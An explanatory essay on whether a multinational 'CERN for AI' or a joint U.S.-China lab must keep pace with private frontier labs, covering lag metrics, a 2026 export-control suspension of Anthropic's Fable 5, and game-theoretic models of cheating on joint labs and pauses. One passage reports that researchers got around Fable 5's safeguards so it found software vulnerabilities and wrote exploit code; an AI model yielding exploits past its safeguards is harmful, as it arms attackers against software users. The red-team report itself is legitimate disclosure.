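# Does an international joint AI project need to match the pace of private frontier labs?

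## What is a joint AI project, and what would keeping pace mean?

A joint AI project is an organisation that several governments fund and oversee to develop or study advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals for one are called "CERN for AI", after the European Organization for Nuclear Research, the physics laboratory that European states founded near Geneva after the Second World War. Such a project would enter a field that private companies lead. The frontier here means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models' capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

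People disagree about whether a joint project has to keep pace with those companies. Some advocates want parity, meaning systems about as capable as the best private ones at about the same time, and think that a project without it would soon be irrelevant. Others would accept a slow project if the law barred everyone else from the most advanced work, if all developers agreed to pause, or if the project's founders chose to stay behind the companies because they thought it safer.

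### One label, several institutions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to *CERN for AI* (2025), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's announcement of a debate on the idea. Two existing schemes have since used the analogy: InvestAI, through which the European Union puts public money into AI, and the International Computation and AI Network, which Switzerland launched. The announcement lists as still unsettled in 2025 whether the money would go into training frontier systems, socially useful applications or basic research on safety, and whether the institution would be one building, a network of sites or just a common fund.

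The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. It found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems), and a joint effort to build frontier models. This account comes second-hand from a reply under the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, and the post's author says the reply was written with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. However, the range of meanings is easy to confirm from the proposals themselves.

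The European version has the most political weight. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, included the idea in her July 2024 political guidelines. Within weeks, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path* (2024), which presented it as a matter of economy, security and geopolitical standing. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* objects that nothing the Commission has started resembles CERN. A treaty set CERN up, only public money pays for it, and no company or single country controls it directly. An older proposal with much the same ambition, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, called for a Multilateral AI Research Institute.

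Wright complained in *CERN to CERN for AI* that many proposals don't make clear whether they aim to promote safety or capabilities. The aim matters for pace because a laboratory that studies the weaknesses of AI models does not need the same models as one that sells access to them.

### Five purposes

Sorting the proposals by what they want the institution to achieve gives five purposes.

**Sovereign access** is the aim that European governments talk about most. Member states want AI systems that no foreign company or government can withdraw from them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for "bridge powers", roughly the states other than the United States and China with substantial money, talent or industry relevant to AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in its summary of the blueprint, cites Airbus and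 CERN as precedents and urges these states to act before they become more dependent on the two leaders.

Another aim is **a balance between rivals**. States that distrust each other would build AI in one laboratory, so that none has to fear that another has secretly pulled ahead. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has sketched a collaboration that would eventually become the world's leading AI developer. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* mentions the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER among possible comparisons, and both brought rival powers into one project. "Balance" can also be used more loosely, for a counterweight to rivals who are not members. According to The Living Library, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors proposed a research facility of this kind for academics, to counter American and Chinese strength in AI.

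**Benefit sharing** means giving countries that did not build an AI system access to it or a share of its gains. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" for this purpose. The paper acknowledges that the Collaborative might hold back from distributing a powerful general-purpose system widely because it would also have military and criminal uses, and that poorer societies face serious obstacles to using AI even when they have access.

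The same paper describes a second body, an "AI Safety Project", whose purpose is **safety research**. Ho and colleagues worried that the project might not get adequate access to the companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from labs where they could do more good. Chatham House, the London policy institute, saw a gap for such a body because Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had each created a national AI safety institute, but there was no single, coordinated institution for the world.

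**Sole control of dangerous development** is the most far-reaching form of joint project. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on extreme risks, described an arrangement in which one international facility would carry out all frontier training runs.

Actual proposals often combine these purposes. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* proposes a single institution to train sovereign models, advance safety research and anchor partnerships with other states. Such an institution could be fast enough for one of these tasks and far too slow for another, so any judgement of its pace needs to specify the task.

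### Three assumptions behind any view on pace

People often disagree about how fast a joint project must go because they disagree about what competitors will do, how well rules will bind them, or what the project is for.

In *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the verdict on a joint project depends on whether the companies keep racing. The paper predicts that if they do, a new European laboratory would end up "structurally 2–3 generations behind" and do little for safety. It strongly supports a joint project that comes with a credible pause and includes Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but considers this unlikely, mainly because of the chief executives' egos.

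A rule that stops the companies works only if it is enforced. In the Future of Life Institute's scheme, an international agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that had signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large quantities of AI chips. A slow laboratory is tolerable under that scheme as long as the import controls work. If a company or a state can get enough chips despite the controls, it can take the lead from a slow laboratory that follows the rules.

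The right comparison for a joint project's systems depends on the project's purpose. A ministry that wants a model for its hospitals will compare the project's model with the ones it could buy. A government that fears what a rival could do with AI has to consider the rival's strongest system, whether or not it has been released.

### Months, points and generations

A developer's lag is the time between the first system reaching a given level of capability and the developer's own system reaching it. Measuring lag requires a scale of capability that stays usable for years. A single test does not work because models soon score close to full marks on it.

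The Epoch Capabilities Index is the usual measure of AI capability. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard test sets for AI models) into one number per model. It also fits a curve to each benchmark, so an index value can be converted into the score a model of that strength should get on that benchmark. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts published data on AI, Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' values is meaningful.

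Those distances are larger than they look. Epoch AI scores the smallest version of GPT-5 at 138.8 on the index and the next size up at 142.0, a gap of about three points. But the larger model solved 19% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the smaller one solved 8%.

As long as the frontier climbs in a straight line, converting between time and points takes one multiplication:

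lag in points = points gained per year × lag in years

Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year, so a laboratory that missed this one technique would have fallen a further 8 points behind every year. If the rate is rounded to 15, a four-month lag is 5 points and a two-year lag is 30. In September 2026 the best score on the index was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model from a laboratory two years behind would then have scored about 137, roughly level with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models from autumn 2024, which Epoch AI lists at 136.6.

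Small lags are hard to measure with Epoch's index. Its 90% range for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0. Those five points equal four months of progress, so a project four months behind is hard to distinguish from one that has caught up.

When the frontier speeds up, a project can also stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in points. Globaia reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 174 by November 2026. Two years earlier, o1-mini still had the best score among reasoning models, because its successor o1 only arrived that December. A project exactly two years behind would thus have seen its deficit grow from 30 points to 37 in two months, without slowing down. To keep the deficit at 30, it would have needed a score of 144, about level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025, which would have cut its lag to about twenty months. (These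 figures are approximate, because Epoch refits the whole index as new models come in, which can move older scores by a few points.) Real lags also vary when measured in months. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four months to fourteen.

Model generations are the loosest of the three measures and the one people use most readily in argument. A generation is whatever a company decides to give a new name. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but only four from o1 to o3. "Two to three generations behind" could therefore mean five to seven years using the GPT interval, or eight months to a year using the o1-to-o3 interval.

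### How fast the frontier is moving

The rise from 167 to 174 took two months, when at the earlier rate it would have taken about six. Globaia leaves open whether it was a one-off. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch dates a previous acceleration, of 90%, to April 2024.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure, the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. It estimates how long each task in a set, mostly in software, takes a human expert, then tests which ones the agent can complete. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. Globaia puts the doubling time of this horizon since 2023 at 129 days, and the leading model's horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours.

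On this scale, a steady lag is a constant ratio between the lengths of the tasks two developers can handle. A developer four months behind the leader can handle tasks about half as long. A developer two years behind can handle tasks about one-fiftieth as long, or about 20 minutes when the leader can handle 17 hours. The table compares the measures. Its third column uses a faster rate, 29 points a year, which METR found at a single company.

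| Lag | Index points at 15 a year | Index points at 29 a year | Time horizon compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 10 | about a half |
| 1 year | 15 | 29 | about a seventh |
| 2 years | 30 | 58 | about a fiftieth |

However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the leading model had passed that mark by April 2026. A joint project whose model reached 16 hours could not tell from this test whether it had caught up or was still a year behind. The choice of tasks also affects measurements below 16 hours. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), although the model had not changed. That increase equals nearly three months of progress at the current rate.

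### What outsiders can see

All these readings except the 29 points a year concern the visible frontier, the most capable systems that outsiders can use or study. Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. If a company does so for three months, a project four months behind the released model is seven months behind the company's newest internal model. That gap is about 9 index points at 15 points a year, or 17 at 29.

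The visible frontier can even move backwards. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government forced the company to withdraw it because of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Any project that measured itself against released models gained ground that day without training anything. For a government that had come to rely on the model, losing it was a reason to want sovereign access.

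The best evidence on the hidden part of the labs' progress comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after three months examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Globaia, METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased models on the company's own version of the Epoch index. The scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, and METR is not sure which estimate is closer to the truth. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can do little to check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publication could speed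 up other developers, which would include a joint project trying to catch up.

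## What does a joint lab lose when it falls behind?

A joint lab that falls behind could lose its members, its researchers, its revenue and its influence over how others develop AI. These are mostly predictions, because no group of governments has yet run a frontier lab. The evidence comes from national AI companies, older European projects and an episode in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models.

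### Dependency or weakness

The argument for keeping up starts with the choice members would face without a joint lab. Abecassis and colleagues describe it as a dilemma for the bridge powers. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on the supplying country, which could copy the state's data, withhold the best capabilities, raise prices or end the service. A state that avoids those systems becomes weak, because the countries that use them pull ahead in productivity, science and military strength. Dependence is more serious in public services, because citizens, unlike a company that can change its supplier, can't opt out of a tax office that runs on a foreign model.

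The memo compares four ways to get advanced AI. Imported closed models are several months behind the best, and the supplier can restrict them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the closed ones by more than six months. National champions also trail, and every country pays for its own. The memo argues that only a multinational partnership can be competitive and protect sovereignty at a bearable cost.

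That comparison omits a multinational partnership that falls behind the frontier. Its members would share the costs and no foreign government could withdraw the model, but they would still have to choose between their own weaker system and a stronger import. Abecassis and colleagues seem undecided about this case. They write that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence", and that even a failed attempt would leave useful datasets, infrastructure and skills. Yet they also claim that only frontier-competitive systems would make members less vulnerable to dependency and weakness. They count models "at or near" the state of the art as frontier models but don't say how near, so it is unclear whether a six-month lag would count as success.

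A country can also soften this dilemma by importing the best model and keeping a weaker one in reserve. The reserve's value depends on how likely the country is to lose access to the imported model and on what alternatives it would still have.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details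 of the security concern.

Under export controls, the department required a licence to export either model or transfer it to a foreign national in the United States, and it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security, a legal forum, thought its most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

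Lawyers disagreed about whether the law allowed this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether the government could treat customers' use of these models as an export, since customers use them over the internet and never receive a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for industry and security, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

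Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

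Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Its letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By then Anthropic had also trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

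This is good evidence that dependence is risky. A single government department cut off every foreign customer from a leading model in one evening, without publishing its reasons. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts that the administration also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and later relented. The cutoff is weaker evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce its allies, because the stated concern was security, American customers lost the models as well, and the interruption was short.

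The suspension also does little to support the case for a slow joint lab. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. A joint lab's model would have been useful to most of them only if it had been better than Opus 4.8 and every other model still on sale. A lab further behind than that is insurance against a much broader cut-off that covers all American models.

Even a joint lab that fully matched the frontier labs would still be exposed to government restrictions on its chips. Noetra, a Japanese project that develops AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that relying on these chips leaves the project within reach of American law. The US government used that power in 2025, when it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the decision.

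### How much does a small gap cost?

The other half of the dilemma depends on how much a country loses by using a weaker model. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, argues that even small gaps will decide competition. Companies with inferior AI would lose business to rivals with better systems, much as high-frequency traders lose money when their connections are microseconds slower. Governments would struggle to process a flood of AI-written filings, lawsuits and public comments. Attackers would use stolen, jailbroken or open-weight models to run cyberattacks or develop weapons, and a country with weaker AI would be less able to stop them.

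If Leicht is right, the harm begins with the first month of lag and keeps growing. But his economic examples, high-frequency trading and AI development itself, come from markets where tiny advantages are unusually valuable. Such an advantage matters less to a hospital that schedules operations with last year's model. The security argument is stronger, though it sets a different standard. Defenders have to match their attackers, whom Leicht expects to have "near-leading" systems. A lag of a few months might therefore be tolerable against criminals but would be dangerous against a state with its own frontier lab.

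Leicht concludes that middle powers should import frontier AI because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build it. He distinguishes three risks of importing, and only the worst calls for a model of one's own. A country can deal with price rises by making it easy to switch vendors. It can soften limits on service by buying computing capacity in several places beforehand. For a complete cut-off, he recommends secure data centres for national security work and a "fast follower", a developer that stays a short way behind the frontier by copying what works. European allies could share a company like France's Mistral as their fast follower.

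So even this critic sees a role for a trailing lab, as long as nobody expects it to catch up. Leicht wrote before the June suspension and regarded a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporting country's credibility for years. The suspension lasted nineteen days, which was too short to test that prediction.

### Members buy elsewhere

A government that funds a joint lab while its ministries and companies prefer a better foreign model pays twice, and its finance minister will ask why. There is no record of a member leaving a joint frontier lab for this reason. The closest evidence is Europe's experience of paying for shared infrastructure. In February 2025 the EU announced an ambition of €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. The July 2026 tender offered up to €10 billion of public money, and Brookings notes that the public commitment had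 shrunk. The first centre should open around mid-2028, so governments had lowered their offer before any centre could fall behind. European states also compete over who will host the computers, whose company will lead and who will pay. A joint lab could lose members over such disputes whether or not it keeps pace with private labs.

Lag in itself probably hurts a joint lab only past a certain point. As long as the joint model is better than anything else members can get on secure terms, they have a reason to pay for it, even if an American company has something stronger. The obvious comparison is with the best open-weight model, which a member can run on its own computers and no foreign company can switch off. Abecassis and colleagues put these models more than six months behind the closed frontier overall, and about three months behind in certain capabilities. By that estimate, a joint lab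 nine months behind would be asking members to pay for a model worse than one they could download for free.

However, some buyers care who supplies a system as well as how good it is. Brookings expects regulators and insurers to reject Chinese control systems in critical infrastructure at any price, and it wants middle powers to build for that market. Under its proposal, the middle powers' governments would commit a set share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications and defence, and only countries that kept contributing would get the shared compute and models. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so even a small share would far exceed the gigafactory money. Airbus had binding launch orders of this kind. Gaia-X, a planned European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for delivering,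 and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

Binding orders would keep the money coming, but ministries that had to use the joint model would be working with a worse tool, and the further the lab fell behind, the worse that tool would be by comparison. Leicht fears that governments will protect a trailing champion with procurement rules and burdens on foreign rivals, then put off changing course because they would have to admit that they had wasted the money. Brookings' version limits the damage if governments restrict the orders to uses where they would have paid extra for control anyway. If the orders covered all public purchases, they would keep members in the project long after it had stopped being useful to them.

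### Researchers

Talent is the loss most likely to compound, because a slow lab attracts fewer good researchers and then becomes slower. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers, despite abundant compute and data. They think a joint project would have to offer an inspiring vision, sufficient resources and leading-edge work to attract such researchers. A lab that is clearly behind would find it hard to offer leading-edge work.

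They argue that a joint project could recruit because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That group would include a Canadian who has lived in California for twenty years and has no wish to leave. The count shows how large the pool is, but not how many would move or how far behind the lab could fall before they left.

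The effect probably also differs by field. People who want to build the world's most capable model have a reason to leave at almost any lag. Someone who studies how models deceive their users would have little reason to leave until the lab's models were too weak to show that behaviour.

The Fable 5 suspension did give a joint lab one recruiting argument. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the company's two best models, and the government took two weeks to exempt them. Researchers who worry about that risk might accept a somewhat weaker model that no foreign government can take away.

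### Revenue and the second mover

Because developing a model is expensive but serving another customer is cheap, Abecassis and colleagues infer that a few leaders will take most of the market and spend the income on extending their lead. They cite the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project and Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic as signs that the leaders expect a durable advantage. These investments reflect investors' expectations, which could be wrong.

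Leicht adds that a follower's finances could get worse even if its lag stayed the same. He supposes that following costs a fixed percentage of what the leaders spend, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4 times a year. If a follower always spent a tenth as much, its costs would rise almost fourteenfold in three years, with no matching rise in sales. That would eventually put a private company out of business. A publicly funded lab can survive without profits, but only if its members keep increasing their contributions, so losing revenue also increases the risk of losing members.

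Jesús Saa-Requejo, an investor, disputes that the money will go to model developers at all. *The smart second mover*, which he co-wrote for the blog Silicon Continent, argues that Europe should give up trying to build foundation models and become very good at using them. Several similar companies sell AI and its price has collapsed, which the post treats as signs that models are becoming a commodity. In that case, the profits would go to the firms that integrate AI best. The post compares Europe to nineteenth-century Germany and the United States, which had to apply technologies that Britain had developed first.

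Their strategy depends on fast adoption and on competition among suppliers. Europe would loosen its rules on AI in manufacturing and health care, pool industrial data, and require developers to use standard interfaces so that customers can switch models cheaply. They acknowledge the danger that suppliers could still capture much of the value, as Apple and Google do by controlling phone operating systems, while mobile networks became "dumb pipes". They answer that Spotify and SAP built global businesses on other companies' platforms.

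If this is right, a lab that falls behind loses little revenue worth having. But then the case for a joint lab that sells models is weak however fast it moves, since its members could buy commodity models instead. Relying on bought models also works only if suppliers keep selling. Standard interfaces would have made it easy to replace Fable 5 in June, when other American models were still available, but an order covering all American models would have left only Chinese and European ones to switch to.

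### Influence

Abecassis and colleagues expect countries with strong models to help write the world's rules on AI, and countries without them to follow rules made in Washington and Beijing. They give no example of a government whose influence rose or fell with the quality of its models. Europe is at least a partial counterexample. It trails in AI, yet Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. (Brookings is not satisfied with this, and calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".)

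Its own recommendation is agency without parity. Middle powers would pool what needs scale, such as major training runs, computing centres and testing, and leave applications to individual countries and companies. They would keep buying American systems but have enough alternatives to bargain. Much of their bargaining power would come from elsewhere in the supply chain, because Europe, Japan and South Korea make chipmaking machines, optics and memory that the American AI industry needs. Chatham House likewise suggests becoming indispensable in one part of the chain. The research group Forethought would have middle powers help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI, though it concedes that such access is hard to secure.

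Access to other developers' models may matter more to a joint lab's views on safety than the quality of its own models. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside groups test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. After the launch, a report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government to act. Neither the outside testers nor the Amazon researchers needed a better model than Fable 5 to find something worth reporting. A joint lab could do the same work even if its own models were weak, as long as the companies and their governments gave it access. The June order, which covered every foreign national, shows how quickly that access can end.

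### When the lag matters most

Winter-Levy and his colleagues sort the possible futures for middle powers by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", their term for how far the best systems are ahead of open-source models and other cheap options. Combining the two gives four scenarios, which they call Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

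The premium determines how far a lab can trail before its members have no use for its model. If the best free model is seven months behind the frontier, the lab has to be less than seven months behind to offer them something extra. When the premium is small, the lab has to be almost at the frontier to beat the free model, but its members also lose little by using the free model instead. They would then do better to spend the money on adoption, as Saa-Requejo recommends.

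The faster AI advances, the further behind in capability each month of lag leaves a joint lab. At the faster rate that METR measured inside Anthropic, each month leaves it about twice as far behind. A budget dispute that delays the lab by half a year is a nuisance when progress is slow, but at the faster rate the lab could lose a position that it never regains.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, partly because it has learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts access to the best models. Members would need their own model most in this scenario, even a trailing one, because imports could stop at any time and the free alternatives would be poor. A lab would also find it hardest to follow the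 leaders here, because it couldn't learn from their outputs and might not have enough chips. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the best bet for some countries in this scenario is a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

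## Must a lab shared by rivals be the best in the world?

Middle powers might keep a trailing lab as a reserve in case they lose access to American AI. A lab owned jointly by the United States and China would instead serve to assure each country that the other had nothing better. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose such a lab and argue that it must be the best in the world.

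### The argument for OpenSeek

Their argument has five steps:

1. A race for AI that could guarantee military dominance endangers both countries. The loser might face annihilation, and a country that falls behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.
2. Disarmament costs too much. A government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up the cures and inventions that the same models would produce.
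3. Sharing AI costs almost nothing, because a model is code and the leader keeps its own copy.
4. A promise to share is not credible, because either country could hand over an inferior model and secretly keep a better one.
5. Both countries should therefore own the lab that makes the best models, so that each has them from the start.

Goldstein and Salib nickname the lab "OpenSeek", because it would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it, so it could build the world's largest stock of compute and hire the best researchers. It would train one base model and tune it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also get roughly equal shares of inference compute, the processing power that runs finished models. Their earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation,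 Not a Race* (2025), also proposes an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the profits.

Parity is essential to this design because the lab reassures its owners only while neither could have a better system elsewhere. Suppose OpenSeek fell six months behind Google. Chinese officials would know that the American government could get a stronger system, even if Washington had kept all its promises. American officials would have the same worry about any Chinese programme they couldn't see.

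### Would a trailing country attack?

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that experts dispute whether a country could disable a rival's AI by force without starting a full-scale war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that any country would try. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and striking its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

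The danger therefore depends on how sudden and visible the leader's advance is. If AI improves gradually, or takes years to change what armies can do, a trailing country has time to catch up and little reason to start a war.

A leading state might also calm its rival without sharing anything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a game in which a state that expects a decisive advantage tries to signal that it won't use it against its rival's sovereignty. But the state doesn't make that choice until it has the advantage, when the rival can do little about a broken promise. A joint lab that leads avoids this problem because neither state gets the advantage.

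### A two-state example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Two states own a joint lab, and each can commit all its AI resources to it or hold some back for a secret programme. The secret programme costs 5. If the other state discovers it in time, the partnership collapses into an open race and the cheat loses another 60. If the other state doesn't discover it, the programme may overtake the joint lab, which brings a lead worth V. The expected gain from cheating is

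gain = (1 − p) × q × V − p × 60 − 5

where p is the chance of discovery in time and q is the chance that an undiscovered programme overtakes the lab. The wider the lab's margin, the smaller q becomes. Setting the gain to zero gives the lowest chance of discovery that keeps a state honest:

p = (qV − 5) / (qV + 60)

| Joint lab's margin | Chance of overtaking it (q) | Discovery chance needed if a lead is worth 100 | Discovery chance needed if a lead is worth 400 |
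|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 41% | 75% |
| Wide | 10% | 7% | 35% |

Inspectors need to catch only one secret programme in ten if the margin is wide and the prize modest, but three in four if there is no margin and the prize is the larger one. A lead that could guarantee military dominance, as Goldstein and Salib fear, belongs in the last column or beyond it. So cheating is most tempting under the same belief that makes a joint lab attractive.

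Suspicion makes cheating more tempting. A state with a wide-margin lab, a lead worth 100 and a 20% chance of discovery expects to lose 9 by cheating, so it commits everything. But if it sees a one-in-four chance that its partner is secretly ahead, and a programme of its own would spare it a loss of 50 in that case, the value of cheating rises by 12.5, turning the expected loss into a gain of 3.5. If the partner learns of the programme, it will become more suspicious too.

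*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly compares agreements by how little each would increase the first defector's chance of winning. A joint lab does poorly by this measure because it gives the defector a head start. A state with a copy of the joint model could keep training it in secret, using chips from its half of the inference compute and researchers who had worked at the lab. The secret programme would start level with the lab, which could then lead only by improving faster. Keeping the model on guarded servers would make this harder, but the country that hosted the servers could then cut the other off, as Washington cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5.

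### Private labs count too

In early 2025, Goldstein and Salib counted four American companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Merging OpenAI with DeepSeek would leave out the other three. If one of them overtook the joint lab, the American government could get a better model from it, even if nobody had planned a secret national programme. The joint lab therefore also has to stay ahead of the private labs in both countries, unless the governments limit what those labs can build.

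Goldstein and Salib suggest that both countries would need less information about other labs if they were confident that the joint lab was ahead. But the countries can't be confident of this without knowing how strong the other labs' best systems are, including unreleased ones.

They answer that the most powerful systems will probably need large, conspicuous computing clusters, which each country can watch for. DeepSeek's success with a smaller cluster, they argue, only suggests that it could do much better with a massive one. Watching for clusters helps less against a rival with a better method than against one that wins by spending more. For example, a count of chips would not have revealed the technique behind reasoning models.

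### Would equal models mean equal power?

Goldstein and Salib would split inference compute among countries because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. But countries also differ in their factories, their data and how quickly their armed forces adopt new tools. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. A country that is better at those things would get more out of the same model.

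An equal split could upset the balance of power that Goldstein and Salib want to preserve. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to keep an advantage, and giving China half of the inference compute would remove much of it. Giving China less would leave it with fewer copies of the model and a reason to feel threatened.

The two governments would also struggle to tell whether they were equal. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and two states that assess it differently could both enter a war expecting to win. A shared model would remove one cause of such mistakes, because each side would know how good the other's official model was. Each would know much less about what the other's armed forces had done with the model.

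### A ceiling on everyone

If each country only needs to know that the other isn't ahead, a verified limit on both might reassure them as much as a leading joint lab would. Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes this approach. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so that both can take their time over safety without worrying that the other is racing ahead. Under Plan A, development would pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040.

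This weakens the argument against disarmament. Both countries would keep the benefits of every model below the ceiling and would get the benefits of stronger ones five years later.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how long such a pause could last. Gan chose illustrative payoffs for each country: 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it alone breaks the pause and succeeds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If the rival detects cheating in time, both race and each gets 1.0. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

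But deterring a rival is easier than reassuring a frightened government. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause.

The pause also gets harder to maintain over time. Compute keeps growing while the frontier stands still, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, but less than six if it starts two years into the pause. After about 19 months, the countries are no longer willing to do what it would take to deter cheating.

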